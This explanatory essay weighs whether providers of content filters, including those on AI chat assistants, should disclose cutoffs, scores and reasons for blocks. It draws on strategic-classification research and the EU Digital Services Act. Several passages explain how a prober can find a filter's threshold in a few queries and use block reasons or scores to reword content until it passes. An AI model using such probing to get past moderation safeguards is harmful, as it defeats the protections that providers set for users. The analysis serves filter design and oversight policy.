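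Suppose a forum's filter scores messages from 0 to 99, and ten people write a message at each score. The forum wants to block messages that originally score 60 or more. Rewording a message takes 0.2 units of effort for each point it lowers the score. Lowering the score by nine points takes 1.8 units, which is worthwhile for the writer, but lowering it by ten takes 2, which isn't.

| Original score | Published cutoff of 60 | Published cutoff of 51 |
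|---|---|---|
| 50 or less | allowed | allowed |
| 51 to 59 | allowed | reworded to 50, allowed |
| 60 to 68 | reworded to 59, allowed (error) | blocked |
| 69 or more | blocked | blocked |

With a published cutoff of 60, 90 people reword their messages to score 59, so 100 messages score just below the cutoff instead of ten. Lowering the cutoff to 51 removes all 90 errors, but 90 people with acceptable messages now have to reword them. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a similar example, in which the designer raises the bar for acceptance from 50 to 52 and honest people at 50 and 51 have to work to reach it.

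If nobody knew the cutoff or tried to guess it, the forum could leave it at 60. The filter would make no errors, and no honest user would have to reword anything. This is the best argument for secrecy, but it holds only while the cutoff stays secret.

The model also treats a reworded message as just as harmful as the original. That is reasonable for a spammer who disguises an advertisement, but not for a forum member who deletes a slur. Some of the bunching below a published cutoff may therefore come from people following the rule.

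### Would the secret last?

Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because information can leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. A prober needs about seven queries to find a cutoff among 100 levels, or two if the filter has four settings. Secrecy still works against someone who posts one angry message without testing the filter first, but much less well against a spammer who expects to send thousands.

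In cryptography, the long-standing rule for such cases is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, which its users can easily replace. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should not depend on a secret design.

A cutoff resembles a key in that the provider can change it in seconds, but it would be a very weak key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and with a good cipher a wrong guess doesn't show whether the guesser was close. A cutoff may have only 100 possible values, and every reply narrows the range. Changing the cutoff regularly only makes the prober repeat a short search. A provider should therefore choose its other defences assuming that determined attackers know the cutoff.

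A provider can follow Kerckhoffs's principle without publishing the whole classifier. A good cipher stays secure when its design is public, but every classifier makes mistakes, and someone with a complete copy can search for them without querying the provider. Keeping the classifier's weights private may protect it for much longer than hiding the cutoff.

### When secrecy makes the filter less accurate

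Secrecy can also cause errors. In the forum example, the published cutoff of 51 produced no errors because people knew how far to reword their messages. If the forum keeps the same cutoff secret, people have to guess how much rewording is enough.

| Where senders think blocking starts | What people with scores of 51 to 59 do | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 51 (correct) | all reword to 50 | 0 |
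| 55 | some reword to 54, the rest change nothing | 90 |
| 47 | those at 51 to 55 reword to 46, the rest give up | 40 |

A guess that is only four points too lenient causes all 90 acceptable messages in this range to fail, while one that is four points too strict discourages 40 people from making a change that would have worked.

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, call this loss the price of opacity:

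price of opacity = error rate when people respond to their guess − error rate when they respond to the published rule

Ghalme and colleagues proved that secrecy makes a classifier less accurate whenever the share of people whose result depends on knowing the rule is more than twice the published classifier's error rate. Suppose that share is 10% and the published classifier is wrong 3% of the time. Secrecy can correct at most those 3%, so at least 7% of people go from a correct result to a wrong one, and the error rate rises by at least four percentage points.

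The researchers then simulated how applicants would respond to a credit rule, using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. When applicants had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. Even when each had seen 4,096 results, the loss was about four points. With little information, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed under a published rule failed under the secret one. People with few connections on the site's social network were particularly disadvantaged because they had fewer results to learn from.

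These figures probably don't carry over to content filters. Most loan applicants care about the cutoff, while most users of a filtered chat assistant never come near it. The study also compares secret and published versions of a rule that the firm has already made stricter to allow for gaming. A firm that leaves its rule unchanged and keeps it secret can do better, as the forum did with its secret cutoff of 60. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative, and found this in a simulated population of two overlapping groups.

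*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) extends the question to repeated decisions. People in its model cannot see the current classifier, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the classifier can multiply the upper bound on the designer's mistakes by 1 / (1 − γ), where γ determines how much weight older classifiers get. At γ = 0.9, the bound is ten times as high. The bound describes the worst case, so a real filter might make far fewer mistakes.

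A provider that sets a stricter cutoff to offset gaming should not hide it from the honest users who have to adapt to it. Providers can also disclose only some information about the cutoff. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of the field, describes research on releasing just enough information for qualified people to pass without helping others to game the rule.

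### Four things a provider can disclose

Arguments about secrecy often treat a filter as either open or closed, but a provider can make separate decisions about four kinds of information.

| What the provider discloses | What an honest user gains | What a prober gains |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | knows what is forbidden before writing | a list of categories to test |
| Numerical cutoff | little, without the scores | a few saved queries |
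| Reason for one decision | can correct the message or appeal | knows which category or rule caused the block |
| Score | can see how close the message was | can rank items and see whether each change helped |

A forum's written policy might allow swearing but not threats, and give examples of both. Publishing the policy should do little harm, because the classifier applies it imperfectly, so a prober can't work out the classifier's cutoff from it.

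A published cutoff helps a prober most if they can rent the same filter. Even then, it may save them only the two messages they would otherwise send to the target application to identify its setting, though those messages might have given the application's developer a chance to notice the prober.

Developers who use a hosted filter need to know its cutoff. A developer who sets a threshold of 0.6 has to test whether it suits the application, and can't do that if the provider hides the number or changes it without notice. The question is usually whether the developer should tell end users.

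Giving a reason for a block helps a prober more than publishing the policy does. If the reply names violence as the cause, the prober can rule out the hate-speech category and keep searching for the violence cutoff. But an honest user needs the same information to know what to change. A reply such as "we blocked this message because it appears to threaten someone" seems a reasonable compromise.

Scores give a prober the most information, and rounding them only partly reduces it. End users rarely need a score if the filter gives a clear reason for its decision, so the case for sharing scores is strongest for developers and auditors.

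### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online services such as social networks and search engines. It requires some of them to explain their decisions, but the explanation does not have to include a cutoff or a score.

In the text published by the Council of the EU, Article 17 applies to providers of hosting services, such as file-sharing and web-hosting companies. If such a provider removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends the user's account, because the content is illegal or breaks the provider's terms, it must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must cover:

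- what the provider has done, and for how long if that is relevant
- the facts it relied on, and whether it used automated tools
- the law or the term of the contract that the content allegedly breaks, and why
- how the user can challenge the decision

A forum could probably comply by stating that its automated filter had classified a post as a threat, quoting the relevant passage and rule, and explaining how to appeal. The duty falls on the forum, not on the company that rents it the filter. But the forum can explain an automated block properly only if the filter returns at least the category, so a filter that returns only "blocked" may be hard for a customer with this duty to use.

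Article 17 does not apply if the provider has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is "deceptive high-volume commercial content". According to the Act's introductory notes, this means content that people spread by manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. A large spam campaign would fall under this exception, so a platform doesn't have to explain every block to the spammers.

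Most threshold probing probably would not fall under the exemption for high-volume commercial content. Seven test messages are not high-volume, and messages that test a hate-speech cutoff are not commercial. Even probing from thousands of fake accounts might not qualify if the messages advertised nothing. So a platform that suspects probing should not assume it can stop giving reasons.

The Act also restricts some responses to probing. Its introductory notes list shadow banning, in which a platform hides a user's posts without telling them, as a restriction of visibility. If a platform secretly applied a stricter cutoff to a suspected prober, it would probably have to give that user a statement of reasons for each post it hid. Online platforms, except for small ones, must also let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision, and cannot rely on automated systems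 alone to decide complaints. A platform that closes accounts after a fixed number of blocks therefore needs staff to handle complaints.

### Does the law cover AI chat services?

Whether Article 17 covers AI chat services is still unclear. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This category is for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, elections and fundamental rights.

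This does not make ChatGPT a hosting service. The Commission described it as a "hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", as quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* that the discussion site Reddit and the gaming service Roblox count as online platforms because they let users spread content to the public. Article 17 therefore fits a removed Reddit post much better than a blocked prompt.

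The legal scholar Tobias Mast considers the Commission's classification defensible. But in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026), he points out that some of the Act's rules fit chatbots imperfectly, because legislators designed it for services that distribute other people's content and chatbots also create their own. The Commission had not yet published its decision when he commented in early September.

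The ordinary chat function is the most uncertain part. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, but argue that it may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. In *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, an opinion piece published before the designation, Kaun (2026) argued that chatbots which store users' inputs and reach millions of people should have the same duties as other online services.

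Even if a chat service counted as a hosting service, Article 17 would fit some blocks better than others. It concerns information the user provided, so it would be hard to apply to an answer written by the model. A blocked prompt comes from the user, but the service may not have hidden it from anyone. Article 17 would apply most clearly to a suspended account or the removal of a file or conversation the user had stored or shared. A shop's chat assistant that neither stores nor publishes its customers' content probably has no duty under Article 17 to explain a block.

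### Auditors and researchers

An auditor who wants to check a secret cutoff has to probe the filter to find it. A provider can avoid most of this probing by giving the auditor the cutoff and the scores in confidence. The auditor can then check the cutoff with one item just below it and one just above, instead of searching 100 levels. Measuring how often the filter is wrong still takes a large, varied sample.

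The Digital Services Act requires very large services to have an independent audit every year. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) notes that the companies choose their own auditors. The services must also assess risks, taking into account their moderation systems and any manipulation or "automated exploitation" of the service, which could include large-scale probing.

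Vermeulen and Lemoine describe two ways for outside researchers to get data. Vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks or to judge whether a company's countermeasures are adequate. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers who have not been vetted, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface.

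The vetted route looks much more useful for a filter study, because a researcher could ask for the thresholds in use, the number of blocks in each category and a sample of scores with users' identities removed. The public route may offer little on a chat service, where most conversations are private. As Vermeulen and Lemoine describe them, both routes provide access to data, but neither clearly permits researchers to send thousands of harmful test messages or protects their accounts from suspension. A researcher who wants to test the live filter should still get the provider's agreement.

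These rules also leave out much of the market. A company that rents a stand-alone filter to businesses may have no duty to give researchers access, even if the applications that use its filter reach millions of people. Access then depends mostly on the contract. A customer can ask for the right to test the filter, publish its error rates and share its settings with an auditor under a confidentiality agreement.
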